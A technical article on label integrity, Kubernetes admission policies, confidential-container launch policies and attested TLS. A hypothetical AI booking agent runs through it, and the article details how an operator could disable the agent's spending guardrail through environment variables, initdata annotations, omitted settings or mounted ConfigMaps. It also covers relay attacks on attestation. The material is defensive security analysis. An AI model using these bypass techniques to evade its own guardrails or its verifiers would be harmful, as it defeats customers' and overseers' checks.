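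Some of the belief that Kubernetes labels are immutable comes from confusing labels with selectors. In *Can you explain : "Labels are immutable as of API version apps/v1"*, a forum user, Vampouille, tested the claim and changed the labels of both a Deployment and its pods. Another user explained that the immutable part is the selector. A Deployment uses its selector to identify its pods, so changing it could accidentally leave them all unmanaged.

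### Content addressing and write protection

Image labels and container labels are both hard to change, but for different reasons. An image is content-addressed, meaning its name is a hash (or digest) of its content, so anyone with the original digest can detect an edited copy.

A container label is write-protected by a program that blocks edits. The label's name doesn't depend on its value, so the customer can't check the value by recomputing the name. They have to trust that the program was working and that nobody bypassed it. On a Docker machine, an administrator could bypass it by editing the files in which Docker stores its settings.

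Operators can add both kinds of protection to Kubernetes, usually by pinning images by digest, signing images, setting admission policies and limiting what nodes may change.

### Pinning and signing images

Whoever writes a pod's specification can pin an image by naming it by digest instead of by tag. If the specification gives both, Kubernetes uses only the digest to download the image, according to Kubernetes' *Images*. Pinning protects against anyone who can move the tag, including the developer and the registry (the server that stores the images). Without it, moving a tag can leave a cluster running a mix of old and new code under one name.

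A pin doesn't restrict anyone who can edit the pod's specification, because they can replace the digest. It also relies on the node. By default, a node uses its local copy of a pinned image if it has one, and the node's software checks whether that copy is the right one. An administrator of the node could change this software. A pin still helps an honest operator who is worried about a compromised registry, but it does little for a customer who distrusts the operator.

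Some clusters have an add-on that replaces each image tag with a digest when someone creates a pod, so later changes to the tag don't affect the pod. But if an attacker has already moved the tag, the add-on pins the attacker's image.

Signing adds evidence about who approved an image. The developer's build system signs the image digest, which covers the image labels as well as the files. According to iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, part of a Kubernetes course, a fully compromised registry can't get its own code into the cluster if the right checks are in place. Security then depends on whoever holds the build system's keys. The Open Container Initiative's *oci image spec* lists signatures only as an optional feature that future versions may include, so the checks have to come from other tools. Kyverno and Gatekeeper, two programs that enforce rules on clusters, can require every image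 to be signed.

A signature restricts anyone without the signing key, as long as the cluster checks it, but the operator could turn off the check. The operator could also run an old version of the booking agent with a known flaw, since its signature would still pass the check unless the rules excluded that version. The signature doesn't cover container labels or pod labels.

### Admission policies

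Pinning and signing don't stop anyone from editing a pod label. For that, a cluster needs an admission policy, a rule that the API server applies to a request before it saves the change. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes a built-in version in which authors write rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions. In a CEL rule, "oldObject" is the existing record and "object" is the record that the requester wants to save. This expression freezes the label "guardrail":

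```
object.metadata.labels['guardrail'] == oldObject.metadata.labels['guardrail']
```

If someone tries to change "v3-on" to "v3-off", the two sides differ and the API server rejects the request. A new pod has no old record, so the policy should apply only to updates. A person with permission to delete and create pods can therefore still get a different label by replacing the pod. To control the first value, the policy's author needs a second rule that lists the values allowed at creation.

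The rule has no effect until an administrator adds a binding, which specifies where the rule applies and what happens when a request breaks it. The binding can deny the request, warn the requester, or only record the violation in the audit log. If it only warns or logs, the label still changes.

The failure policy determines what happens when the expression causes an error. If someone deletes the "guardrail" label, the expression refers to a key that no longer exists, so it causes an error instead of returning "false". By default, the API server rejects the request. If the failure policy is "Ignore", the request succeeds. An attacker could then delete the label in one request and add it back with a new value in the next, because both requests would cause errors that the API server ignores.

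Policies often have exceptions too, and some of these depend on labels. The bindings in Kubernetes' examples use labels to select namespaces, which are named sections of a cluster. Anyone who can relabel a namespace could therefore exempt it from the policy. Another example restricts where images may come from but exempts any Deployment with the label exempt=true. A third skips every request that comes from a node. All of these can be sensible for an operator who wants to prevent mistakes. To check a claim that "a policy protects the label", a customer would need to read the policy, its binding and the permissions of everyone who can edit the labels that the policy and binding use.

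### Limits on what a node may change

A node needs some access to the API server to report on its pods, and an attacker who takes over the node gets that access. A separate Kubernetes control, NodeRestriction, limits what nodes may change. Kubernetes' *Extended NodeRestrictions for Pods* (2019) proposed extending this control to pod labels, because an attacker could use them to change how other parts of the cluster behave. For example, an attacker who controlled one node could give a pod the label that a service uses to select pods, and the service would start sending it traffic. In the booking agent's case, the attacker could receive customers' requests.

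The proposal identified two ways the kubelet, the program that manages pods on a node, could set pod labels and annotations. The kubelet could change them through the updates it sends on each pod's status. It could also start a pod from a file on its own disk and then create a "mirror pod", a record that makes the local pod visible to the API server. The proposal would forbid all label changes through status updates and allow only approved label keys on mirror pods. It didn't restrict annotations, though that could be reconsidered if someone presented a concrete need. The proposal's page lists it as alpha, the earliest stage of a Kubernetes feature.

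These limits restrict only what a compromised node can write to the API server. If the API server rejects a mirror pod, the kubelet still runs the pod locally. The program then runs without any record in Kubernetes, so there is no label to check.

### The cluster administrator

The cluster administrator can bypass all of these controls. Kubernetes doesn't let an admission policy prevent changes to policy bindings. An administrator could delete the binding, change the booking agent's label from "v3-off" to "v3-on", and restore the binding a minute later. A customer who then read the label and the policy would see nothing wrong with either. The audit log might record the changes, but the administrator may control that as well.

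Write protection has limited value against an untrusted operator, because the operator runs the API server that enforces the admission policies. These policies work well against careless colleagues, faulty deployment tools and attackers with few permissions, but most confidential computing products are meant to protect against the operator. A customer who trusts the operator to enforce the policy could almost as well trust the operator's word about the guardrail.

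### A fixed label with the wrong version

A label can also be wrong without an attacker. PatchMon's *Docker container version label goes stale after WUD recreates a container* is a feature request about WUD, a tool that updates Docker containers when a new image comes out. WUD downloads the new image and creates a new container with the old container's settings, which include the labels from the old image. Docker treats these as labels set by the caller, so they override the new image's labels. The new container then has the old version label even though it runs the new version.

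The request is a single report with no replies, but the behaviour it describes follows from Docker's documented rules. The request suggests that WUD copy labels from the new image if their keys start with an approved prefix, such as the OCI's standard prefix for image information, and leave all other labels alone. This would fix the version number, but not the booking company's own guardrail label unless someone remembered to add its prefix.

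Suppose the booking company moved the guardrail to an optional add-on in its next release. After WUD's update, the container could still have the label "guardrail version 3: on" with no guardrail in it. The label would be wrong even though nobody had lied and no container's labels had changed during its life. Docker's rule would make the mistake harder to fix, because correcting the label would mean recreating the container again.

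An image label can't go stale in this way, because it stays with the files it came with. But the digest shows only that the developer put this label and these files in the same image, not that the label is accurate. If the developer labeled an image "guardrail version 3: on" when it never had a guardrail, the digest and the signature would still pass every check. For the label to be good evidence, someone has to compare it with the code, or a program has to enforce it, as some systems do with launch policies in image labels.

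The customer also needs to know which image is running. Kubernetes includes an image ID in each pod's status, but the kubelet, which runs on the operator's machine, normally writes that status. The customer can check that an image matches a digest, but must trust the operator's claim that the agent started from that image.

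## How labels and settings are tied to the hardware report

The customer doesn't have to trust the operator about a label or setting if a program inside the TEE reads it, enforces it, and records it in data covered by a trusted signature. The operator can't replace that program undetected, because the launch measurement covers it.

Google's Confidential Space does this with image labels. Confidential Containers and Edgeless Systems' Contrast use a Kubernetes annotation, which seems like an odd choice because annotations are easy to edit.

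### Launch policies in Confidential Space

Confidential Space runs a single container in a confidential virtual machine on Google's cloud. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes three parties that don't have to trust one another: the author who builds the image, the operator who starts the virtual machine, and the owners of the data. The booking company is the author, and the data owner could be the customer or a payment provider that releases a payment key only to an agent it has approved.

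The operator passes settings to the virtual machine through the metadata server, a service from which machines on Google's cloud read their configuration. Google Cloud's *Workload metadata variables* lists these settings, which include the container image to run, a replacement for its start-up command, environment variables and whether to send the program's output to a log. The operator can give these settings any value, so the software in the virtual machine has to treat each one as a possible attack.

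A program called the launcher handles them. It belongs to Google's operating system image and sits on a partition that dm-verity checks against a hash on the measured kernel command line. The launcher downloads the container image and applies the operator's settings only as far as the image's labels permit. Labels that begin with "tee.launch_policy" are launch policies, the author's rules on what the operator may change. With this line in its build file, the booking company would let the operator set the spending limit but no other environment variable:

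```
LABEL "tee.launch_policy.allow_env_override"="SPENDING_LIMIT"
```

Google Cloud's *Create and customize workloads* describes the policies and what happens if the author leaves them out.

| What the operator wants to do | Label that governs it | Result without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the start-up command | allow_cmd_override | The image's own command runs |
| Set environment variables | allow_env_override, a list of names | The launcher doesn't set them |
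| Mount directories held in memory | allow_mount_destinations, a list of locations | No location is on the list |
| Add Linux capabilities (pieces of an administrator's power) | allow_capabilities | Not allowed |
| Send the program's output to a log | log_redirect | Allowed only on Google's debug image |
| Run the container as root | nonroot_container | The operator chooses |

An author who forgets to set launch policies therefore gets a fairly strict container. The exception is the choice between root and non-root, which needs an operating system image from October 2026 or later. If the author requires non-root, a program that breaks out of the container has only unprivileged access to the virtual machine.

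Some of these permissions are broader than they look. The environment policy restricts the names of variables but not their values, so an operator who may set SPENDING_LIMIT may set it to a million dollars. The mount policy only lets the operator add empty directories, but mounting an empty directory over a full one hides the files in it. If the author had permitted mounting over the directory that holds the guardrail's rules, the operator could hide those rules. And if the agent prints its conversations, a company that set log redirection to "always" for debugging would show card numbers to the operator.

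The launcher also measures the container and its configuration into a register of a vTPM, a virtual version of the security chip in many computers. As with Intel's run-time registers, software can only extend this register. The vTPM signs its value. Google's attestation service then checks the signature, replays the log of entries and issues a token, a signed list of facts about the machine and its container.

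The image digest is one of the facts in Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*. Since the digest covers the image's labels, it covers the launch policies too. The token also contains any replacement for the start-up command, every environment variable explicitly passed to the container, and a separate list of the variables that the operator overrode. Suppose a payment provider has approved one version of the booking agent with a limit of $500. Before releasing its key, it should require that:

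- the image digest equals the approved one
- the list of command overrides is empty
- SPENDING_LIMIT is the only overridden variable, and its value is 500
- the machine runs the production version of Google's operating system image, with the support attribute "STABLE".

A token from the debug image can contain the right container digest even though the operator can log in to the machine. Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, warn that a rule could give such a machine access to the data if it doesn't check that the operating system image is marked "STABLE". That attribute doesn't yet guarantee a recent image, because Google supports each stable image for about six months but won't start removing the attribute from expired images until April 2027.

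A data owner can also identify the container more loosely, by its location or its signature. The token includes the image's location, but in Google's example this ends in the tag "latest", so a match proves little. Accepting any image signed with the company's key saves updating the rule for every release. But each release has its own launch policies, and an older release's policies may let the operator change more than the current ones do.

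Google runs both the vTPM and the attestation service, and in its overview it excludes attacks on Google Cloud from the scope. The design therefore protects the booking agent from whoever rents the machine, but not from Google. On machines with Intel TDX, the operator can reduce this reliance on Google by using Intel's Trust Authority as the verifier.

### How an editable annotation gets a fixed hash

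Kubernetes normally runs the containers on a machine under one shared operating system. Kata Containers is open-source software that gives each pod its own small virtual machine, and both Confidential Containers and Contrast use it to run pods in confidential VMs. Inside each virtual machine, a program called the Kata agent creates and manages containers in response to requests from Kata's runtime on the host. Despite its name, the Kata agent contains no language model, and the booking agent is one of the programs it might start.

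All these virtual machines can boot from the same generic files. Confidential Containers warns that two workloads could therefore produce interchangeable reports, even with different container images and operators.

The report needs something specific to the pod, but Kubernetes often changes a pod's description before it reaches the machine, for instance by adding environment variables. Kulke (2025), in *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes*, considers three ways to deal with this, including restricting Kubernetes to predictable operations and logging every request to the Kata agent so that a verifier can replay the log. Restricting Kubernetes is difficult because its interface is huge and keeps growing. Logging is limited because not every TEE has a register for it and some of the values are unpredictable.

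Kata instead puts a policy inside the TEE. The policy fixes values that must not change, such as the image digest. It allows harmless differences, such as the environment variables Kubernetes adds for its services, and rejects other requests by default. The verifier then only has to check which policy is in force.

The policy reaches the virtual machine in initdata, a settings document for the pod. The *Initdata Specification* requires a version number, the name of a hash algorithm and a set of named texts. In outline, the booking agent's document could look like this:

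```
version = "0.1.0"
algorithm = "sha256"

[data]
"policy.rego" = '''rules for the Kata agent'''
"aa.toml"     = '''address of the verifier'''
"cdh.toml"    = '''where to fetch keys, which images to accept'''
```

According to Confidential Containers' *Init-Data*, the developer compresses this document, encodes it as text and puts it in an annotation on the pod. The steps at launch are:

1. Kata's runtime on the host takes the document from the annotation and hashes it.
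2. The host launches the virtual machine with the hash in HOST_DATA on AMD hardware or MRCONFIGID on Intel hardware. The processor repeats this value in every report without checking it.
3. A program inside the virtual machine hashes the document again and compares the result with the field.
4. If the two differ, the launch stops. If they match, the Kata agent starts with the policy from the document.

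In its Contrast software, Edgeless Systems calls the program in step 3 the initdata-processor. It runs before the Kata agent does, so the host cannot send requests before a policy is in force.

The annotation can still be edited like any other. But the virtual machine has its own copy of the document, and the field in the report can't change after launch, so later edits affect only the Kubernetes record and anything started from it afterward.

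A verifier has to compute the expected hash exactly as the host does. AMD's field holds 32 bytes and Intel's 48, so a SHA-384 hash loses its last 16 bytes on AMD, and a SHA-256 hash gains 16 zero bytes on Intel. The hash covers the exact text of the settings file, so the same settings give different hashes when written in JSON and in TOML.

On platforms with a vTPM, software records the hash in the vTPM's register 8 instead. Red Hat's *Configure*, a guide for physical servers with AMD or Intel TEEs, includes steps for calculating the expected value of that register. According to a Red Hat bug report, these servers have no such register, so the check fails. A failed check is better than accepting a bad pod, but an administrator might respond by removing the check.

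Initdata is also not secret, because the host and anyone with permission to list the pods can read it. Edgeless Systems' *Policies* warns that the policy can reveal passwords if the developer fills environment variables from Kubernetes secrets. Red Hat's guide nevertheless says that initdata can include a cryptographic key for authentication, which would be fine only if the key were public.

The guest's own check shows only that the document matches the field, and the host supplied both. A verifier outside the host has to compare the field with the hash of an approved document. Confidential Containers usually uses Trustee, an open-source verifier that releases keys to approved pods. Contrast uses a verifier called the Coordinator, which runs in its own confidential VM. The workload's owner gives it a manifest that lists the expected launch measurements and the permitted initdata hashes, and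 the Coordinator issues certificates only to pods that match.

A customer of a Contrast deployment checks the Coordinator once and then accepts connections from programs that have the Coordinator's certificates. But the workload's owner can update the manifest. If the booking company is the owner, it could add a policy for an agent without a guardrail. A customer who distrusts the company therefore has to read the manifest and the policies behind its hashes, and reread them when they change.

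### Which requests the Kata agent obeys

The host needs to send the Kata agent many routine requests, such as to start a container or report its memory use. But some requests would let the host take over the workload. *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), the cloud company kvant's account of its tests with confidential containers, identifies several of these.

| Request | What the host could do if the policy allowed it freely |
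|---|---|
| CreateContainerRequest | Start any image with any command and variables |
| ExecProcessRequest | Run commands inside the booking agent's container |
| CopyFileRequest | Copy files into the virtual machine |
| ReadStreamRequest | Read whatever the agent prints |
| SetPolicyRequest | Replace the policy with a weaker one, then send any other request |

Developers write the policy in Rego, a language for rules. Long policies are tedious to write by hand, so Kata includes a tool, genpolicy, that generates them from the pod's description. Contrast's command-line tool does the same. For each container, the tool records the image digest and works out the permitted start-up arguments and environment variables from the image and the pod's description. Developers have to run the tool on a trusted machine, because an attacker who can alter its input or output can add an exception to the policy.

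If the policy is generated correctly, Edgeless Systems guarantees that the container runs the intended command and arguments, has no unexpected environment variables, and uses exactly the image configuration and layers that the policy tool read. Image labels are part of the configuration, so this fixes them too. The Kata agent also blocks extra processes in the container and input to it from the host.

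### Three attempts to switch off the guardrail

Suppose the booking agent reads an environment variable called GUARDRAIL when it starts. On Confidential Space, the image sets it to "on", and on a Contrast cluster, the pod's description does. The operator wants to turn the guardrail off without the customer noticing.

On Confidential Space, the operator can try to turn the guardrail off by adding the environment variable GUARDRAIL with the value "off". If the company didn't list GUARDRAIL in its launch policy, the launcher doesn't set the variable, and the guardrail stays on. If the company did list it, perhaps for testing, the guardrail turns off. The image digest is still correct, so a verifier that compares only the digest will approve the machine. The change appears in the token's two lists of environment variables, and to catch it the verifier has to compare at least one of them with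 the expected settings.

On the Contrast cluster, the operator edits the pod's description and restarts the pod. Kata's runtime asks the Kata agent to create a container with GUARDRAIL set to "off". The policy doesn't permit that value, so the Kata agent refuses and the booking agent never starts. HOST_DATA and MRCONFIGID still contain the same hash because the policy hasn't changed, so a verifier sees no difference.

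A launch policy is an image label, so the operator of the Confidential Space machine could build a copy of the image with a more permissive policy, such as one that adds GUARDRAIL to the permitted names. The program files would be identical, but the new label would change the image digest, and the launcher measures the image it downloads. To catch this, the verifier has to compare the digest in the token with the one it approved. Editing the descriptive label "guardrail version 3: on" also changes the digest, but it doesn't affect the guardrail.

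The operator can edit the Contrast pod's Kubernetes label, "v3-on", without changing the guardrail or any value in the report, so the customer should check the policy instead of the label.

The operator's best chance on the Contrast cluster is to change the annotation, because it contains the policy that blocked the environment variable. The operator writes a new policy that permits GUARDRAIL to be "off" and puts the new initdata in the annotation.

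| What the operator does next | What happens | Value that changes in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the pod running | The old policy stays in force | None |
| Restarts the pod | The agent runs with its guardrail off | HOST_DATA or MRCONFIGID |
| Restarts it, but makes the host supply the old hash | The virtual machine stops before the Kata agent starts | None, since no container runs |
| Also removes the program that checks the hash | The agent runs with its guardrail off | The launch measurement |

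The verifier therefore has to check both the launch measurement and the initdata hash. Checking the hash alone is useless if the operator can boot a system that ignores it. The measurement also shows whether the virtual machine can enforce a policy. In an older version of the Kata Containers instructions, policy support was a build option that whoever prepared the guest's files had to turn on.

In kvant's version of this attack, the administrator edits initdata to allow remote commands. The workload starts, but Trustee finds the wrong hash and releases no secrets to it. How much this protects the customer depends on where the secrets come from. If the booking agent needs a payment key from Trustee, the altered agent can't pay for anything. But if the customer types a card number into the agent, the number doesn't pass through Trustee, so the altered agent would receive it unless the customer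 or the customer's software had checked the report or certificate first.

### Settings that can change without changing the report

Confidential Space's token lists the environment variables the container received. Contrast's report contains only the hash of the rules, so a verifier knows what the host was permitted to do but not what it did. If the rules are loose, two pods can behave differently and still have the same HOST_DATA and launch measurement. Edgeless Systems documents several such gaps.

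The host can leave out an environment variable that was present when the developer generated the policy. The Kata agent would reject GUARDRAIL with the value "off", but it would accept a request that doesn't mention GUARDRAIL. If the booking agent treats a missing variable as "off", the operator can disable the guardrail this way, and comparing reports won't reveal it. Tang and Sharma's server makes the same mistake, so an operator could disable its access-token check on a Contrast cluster by leaving out the setting. The developer can prevent this by making the program treat a missing setting as "on" or refuse to start without it.

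The host can also start a pod's containers in any order or omit some of them. If the company runs its guardrail in a separate container beside the agent, the operator could start the agent alone, which would be unsafe unless the agent refuses to pay when it can't reach the guardrail. Kulke attributes the ordering problem to the policy's design. The policy evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so it can't express a rule such as "start the guardrail before the agent". In early 2025, developers were working on policies that do keep a record, but the current Contrast documentation still lists the gap.

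Settings read from mounted files are another gap. Kubernetes stores settings in objects called ConfigMaps and passwords in Secrets, and a pod can receive either as environment variables or as files in a mounted directory. Contrast's tool takes both into account when it works out the permitted variables, but it doesn't check the integrity of any mounted volume except the container's root volume. If the booking agent read its spending limit from a mounted ConfigMap, the operator could raise it from $500 to $50,000 without changing the image digest, the policy or the initdata hash. The company could avoid this by putting the limit in the image or in an environment variable, or by having the agent check a signature on the file.

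A setting outside the pod can expose data too. kvant explains that if the cluster's entry point decrypts incoming traffic before passing it on, the plaintext exists on a machine the operator controls. The operator can then read the card number without modifying the agent. The customer can detect this by checking whether the connection uses the key whose hash is in the attestation report, or a certificate from the Coordinator.

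All of this assumes a restrictive policy, which users don't always have. Red Hat's product originally allowed every request by default. Red Hat's *Implement 'Secure by Default' Kata Agent Policy for all CoCo Deployments* called this a significant risk because people could put workloads into production with remote commands still enabled. Red Hat changed the default in version 1.11 to block remote commands and log reading, but its configuration guide still tells users to supply their own restrictive policy, preferably through initdata.

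Even the sample policy in that guide would not protect the booking agent's guardrail. It blocks remote commands, the reading of output and changes to the policy, but it allows every CreateContainerRequest. The operator could start the agent with GUARDRAIL set to "off", and the initdata hash would still match the approved one. The sample in the Confidential Containers documentation is stricter and accepts only one image digest, but its rule for creating containers doesn't check environment variables, so the operator could still turn the guardrail off. Both are teaching examples, and the Confidential Containers page tells readers to review even generated policies before using them, but a developer in a hurry could easily copy one.

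A good policy can also weaken over time. Kulke notes that Kata serves many users who don't need confidentiality, and that changes to its requests can accidentally open new ways to attack the workload. The booking company would have to review its policy whenever it updated Kata, and give its verifiers a new hash each time it changed a rule.

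## What protocol analysis and theory say a valid report implies

Suppose the booking company's policy is strict, the measurement and the initdata hash match the approved values, and the processor's signature is genuine. The machine that receives the customer's card number may still not be the one that produced the report. Even if it is, the customer has checked only a hash, which doesn't reveal what the program will do with the number.

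### Attested TLS

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, starts each connection with a handshake in which the client and server exchange public values. Using the Diffie-Hellman method, each side combines the other's public value with its own private value, and both arrive at the same secret. An eavesdropper who sees both public values can't compute this secret, from which the two sides derive their encryption keys. The server also proves its name with a certificate and a signature. But as Mihalcea (2026) points out in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, a server that an attacker has taken over can still present a valid certificate.

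Attested TLS adds an attestation report. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, explain how their product Cocos AI, a platform for shared computations in confidential VMs, originally did this:

1. The client sends a random 64-byte nonce.
2. Software in the confidential VM creates a new key pair for this connection. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and requests a report with the result in REPORT_DATA.
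3. The server puts the report in its certificate and signs the handshake with the new private key.
4. The client checks the report, recomputes the hash and compares the two.

A match shows that approved software in a genuine TEE has just requested a report on this public key. The client then concludes that it is connected to that TEE, but this is true only if nobody else has the private key.

### The right software on the wrong machine

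Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has led two formal analyses of attested TLS, which found different attacks. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) studies protocols in which the report replaces the ordinary certificate. In these protocols, the client checks the server's software but not its identity. Someone who controls part of the network can therefore redirect the connection to any server in the world that runs the same software in a TEE, and the client will accept it. The researchers call this a diversion attack.

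Diverting a customer to another server does little harm if that server is uncompromised, because the customer still reaches a genuine copy of the booking agent. But an attacker who has broken into one TEE anywhere could use it to impersonate every server running that software, even if the booking company's own machine has not been compromised.

The obvious remedy is to check the certificate as well as the report. Cocos AI's client skipped the ordinary certificate check because its servers signed their own certificates or used a private certificate authority. Mihalcea's draft recommends that future protocols keep both checks and tie the report to an identifier for the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a similar scheme in which an organisation vouches for its own machines. A certificate protects the customer from strangers on the network, but probably not from a dishonest operator, who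 may well hold the certificate's private key.

### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

The later analysis, by Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, found that preventing diversion is not enough. The ESORICS 2026 security conference accepted the paper. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) summarises its methods and results.

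The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. Such models treat the cryptography as unbreakable and give the attacker control of the network. This one covers the handshake of TLS 1.3 with only the server proving its identity, and it starts from a design that already prevents diversion. The researchers also let the attacker learn the private key that the TEE created for the connection. They then tested whether the report still belonged to the client's own connection, at three levels:

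- Level 1 ties the report to the Diffie-Hellman secret.
- Level 2 ties it to the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages.
- Level 3 ties it to the key that encrypts the client's data, such as the card number.

A design that reaches one level also reaches those below it. The researchers tested seven choices of what to put in REPORT_DATA.

| Value in the report | Where developers used it |
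|---|---|
| The random number that every TLS client sends | Meta's Private Processing, at first |
| A separate nonce for attestation | No product named |
| The early exporter, a value computed from the client's opening message | No product named |
| The server's public key | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
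| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | An early IETF draft |

All seven failed. A client could verify a report from a genuine machine and then encrypt the card number to an attacker's machine. The researchers call this a relay attack. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, none of the products reached even level 1.

None of the seven values depends on the secret that the two ends of the connection share, so the same report would be equally valid for a connection to the TEE and a connection to anyone who has the TEE's key. The researchers propose that the server's signature in the handshake include a value that does depend on this secret. This change reaches level 2. They believe that no report sent during the handshake can reach level 3, because the keys for the client's data don't exist until the handshake is almost over.

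### How serious the relay attack is

The Cocos AI design assumes that the connection's private key stays inside the TEE, and that assumption fails. The design is secure while the key stays there, as Miladinovic and colleagues write in their reply to the analysis, but they concede that the attestation adds no protection if the key leaks.

Attackers might get the key in several ways. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an entry in a security company's database, lists physical access and two kinds of attack that extract secrets from a running processor. Sardar and colleagues add bad random numbers. On some AMD Zen 5 processors, a fault could make an instruction signal success while returning numbers that weren't random enough. An attacker might be able to guess a key built from such numbers. The report would still be valid, because AMD's firmware copies REPORT_DATA without interpreting it. The researchers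 don't claim that this happened to any attested TLS product, but a key can leak this way without anyone breaking the TEE's isolation.

The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. Sardar and colleagues compare this with lower scores for published hardware attacks, such as 5.3 for BadRAM, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is not very convincing, because the relay attack works only after some other failure has exposed the key. Their count of 14 published vulnerability entries also slightly overstates the problem, because three entries are the same Cocos AI flaw under different numbers and another concerns Contrast's container policies, not its connections.

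*TEE Anchor*, on the other hand, assumes that the key can leak only through a physical attack. That seems too optimistic if software bugs and weak random numbers can also expose it. Attested TLS of this kind protects the booking agent's customer only if the TEE's secrets have not leaked, and the report would not reveal a leak.

### What the makers and the IETF did

Cocos AI accepted the finding. The vulnerability record, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* announces that version 0.9.0 reaches level 2. In August 2026 the company published two more advisories, both critical. According to one, its software could accept an AMD report with an empty or missing REPORT_DATA field. The value chosen for that field helps only if the client requires it to be there.

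Privasys, which makes similar software, published five advisories on 3 September 2026 about attestation reports that its programs hadn't tied to the connection. The next day it archived the affected code in two projects and switched to attestation after the handshake. A month later, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) rated an error in Privasys's client software before version 0.5.0 critical.

Edgeless Systems published its advisory in July. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) explains that Contrast accepted any valid report with the right measurements, whichever machine it came from. To exploit this, an attacker had to intercept the traffic and extract secrets from a TEE machine they physically controlled. Limiting Contrast to known machines would block an attacker using their own hardware, but not one who had obtained a key from an approved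 machine. This restriction also requires a trustworthy list of chip identifiers, and participants in the IETF discussion have asked where a customer would get one. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast as vulnerable in September.

They also listed Meta. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the product as the Private Processing system for WhatsApp. Meta's updated specification adds an attestation nonce and the server's key, but this same combination failed in Contrast and Cocos AI. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed the system earlier, without using formal methods, and did not find the relay attack.

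The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group SEAT is writing a standard for attested TLS. The charter the IETF announced forbids changes to TLS's existing messages and commits the group to working with researchers on formal analysis. Sardar (2026) calls the group the first in the IETF with formal analysis in its charter. Developers withdrew one vulnerable draft in July 2026, and the Confidential Computing Consortium archived the code that implemented it.

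Another draft still sends the report during the handshake but adds a way to repeat the attestation later. Sardar and colleagues object that the later attestation alone might prevent relaying, in which case the earlier one only adds complexity. They prefer the design in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), in which the client finishes an ordinary handshake and then asks for a report over the encrypted connection. The server's answer includes a check value whose key comes from that connection's keys, according to IETF (2026) slides, so an answer made for one connection won't pass on another.

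The drawback is that the connection already works before the client has checked anything, so a careless program could send the card number too early. Paul Wouters raised this problem at a meeting in late 2025, where Sardar said the formal analysis of this design was still in progress, according to the minutes in the IETF's *SEAT*. The group had not settled on a design by its March 2026 meeting. In a poll there, 19 of 26 participants said they hadn't read the latest version of the competing draft, according to the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* minutes. In July, *SEAT Architecture*, by Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, proposed a common security argument for the protocol work, based on a value specific to each session.

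*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, a prototype that ties the attestation report to the state of the current connection without changes to the application or its TLS library. It keeps the ordinary check of the server's identity. The researchers tested it on a confidential VM from the Chinese chip maker Hygon.

### From a hash to a property

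A customer connected to the right machine still has only a hash of the software running there. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish what a user wants from the program meant to do it. In their example, a driver wants the car to stop at stop signs. A TEE can show that the car's decision came from running a certain program on certain camera images, but not that the program recognises stop signs. Their point also applies to outside data. A forecast can be wrong even with proof of which website it came from, and so can a hotel's price even with proof that the booking agent read the hotel's real page.

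The hash does not reveal how the program behaves. If a developer changes "greater than" to "less than" in the guardrail, it may approve exactly the payments it should block, and the two versions' hashes don't indicate which one is safe. A verifier who can't see the code therefore learns only that some fixed program ran.

Even a verifier who has the code can't always tell what it does. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A checker can get around this by approving only the programs it can prove safe and rejecting all others, including some safe ones. This is realistic for a short guardrail that compares a payment with a limit, but not for a language model, because nobody knows how to prove from billions of weights that a model will ignore every hidden instruction.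 If the booking company wants outsiders to be able to check its spending limit, it should put the limit in ordinary code that every payment has to pass through.

The most direct way to connect a hash to a property of the software is to publish the source code with a reproducible build. This is the strongest option available for the guardrail, but someone must also read the third-party libraries in the agent's container, because a flaw in one of them could let a payment bypass the guardrail. A company that wants to keep its code secret can't use this approach.

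A company can keep its code secret and still list every release in a public log. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that a phone can't handle. The blog Unmitigated Risk explains that Apple publishes every production build to the log and that users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log. The booking company could do the same by logging only its image digests. As with the logs that the Trusted Computing Group suggests, the log would make it hard to give one customer a special version but wouldn't show that the listed versions are safe. It would also help less if nobody monitored it, which seems likely for a small company.

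### Attesting the property itself

In *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed instead that the hardware attest a trusted language runtime, similar to the one that runs Java programs, which then checks or enforces properties of the application. The verifier needs to know the runtime's hash but not the application's. For the booking agent, a small attested payment program could reject any payment above $500, whichever version of the agent requested it. The company could then update the agent every week without giving customers a new hash. Kata's policy already handles launch settings in a similar way.

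This works for properties that a program can enforce, such as "no payment above $500", but not for ones like "books a hotel that the customer will like". The customer also has to trust the runtime and check that the agent can't pay in some other way. If the agent holds the card number and can open a web page, it may be able to pay without going through the attested payment program.

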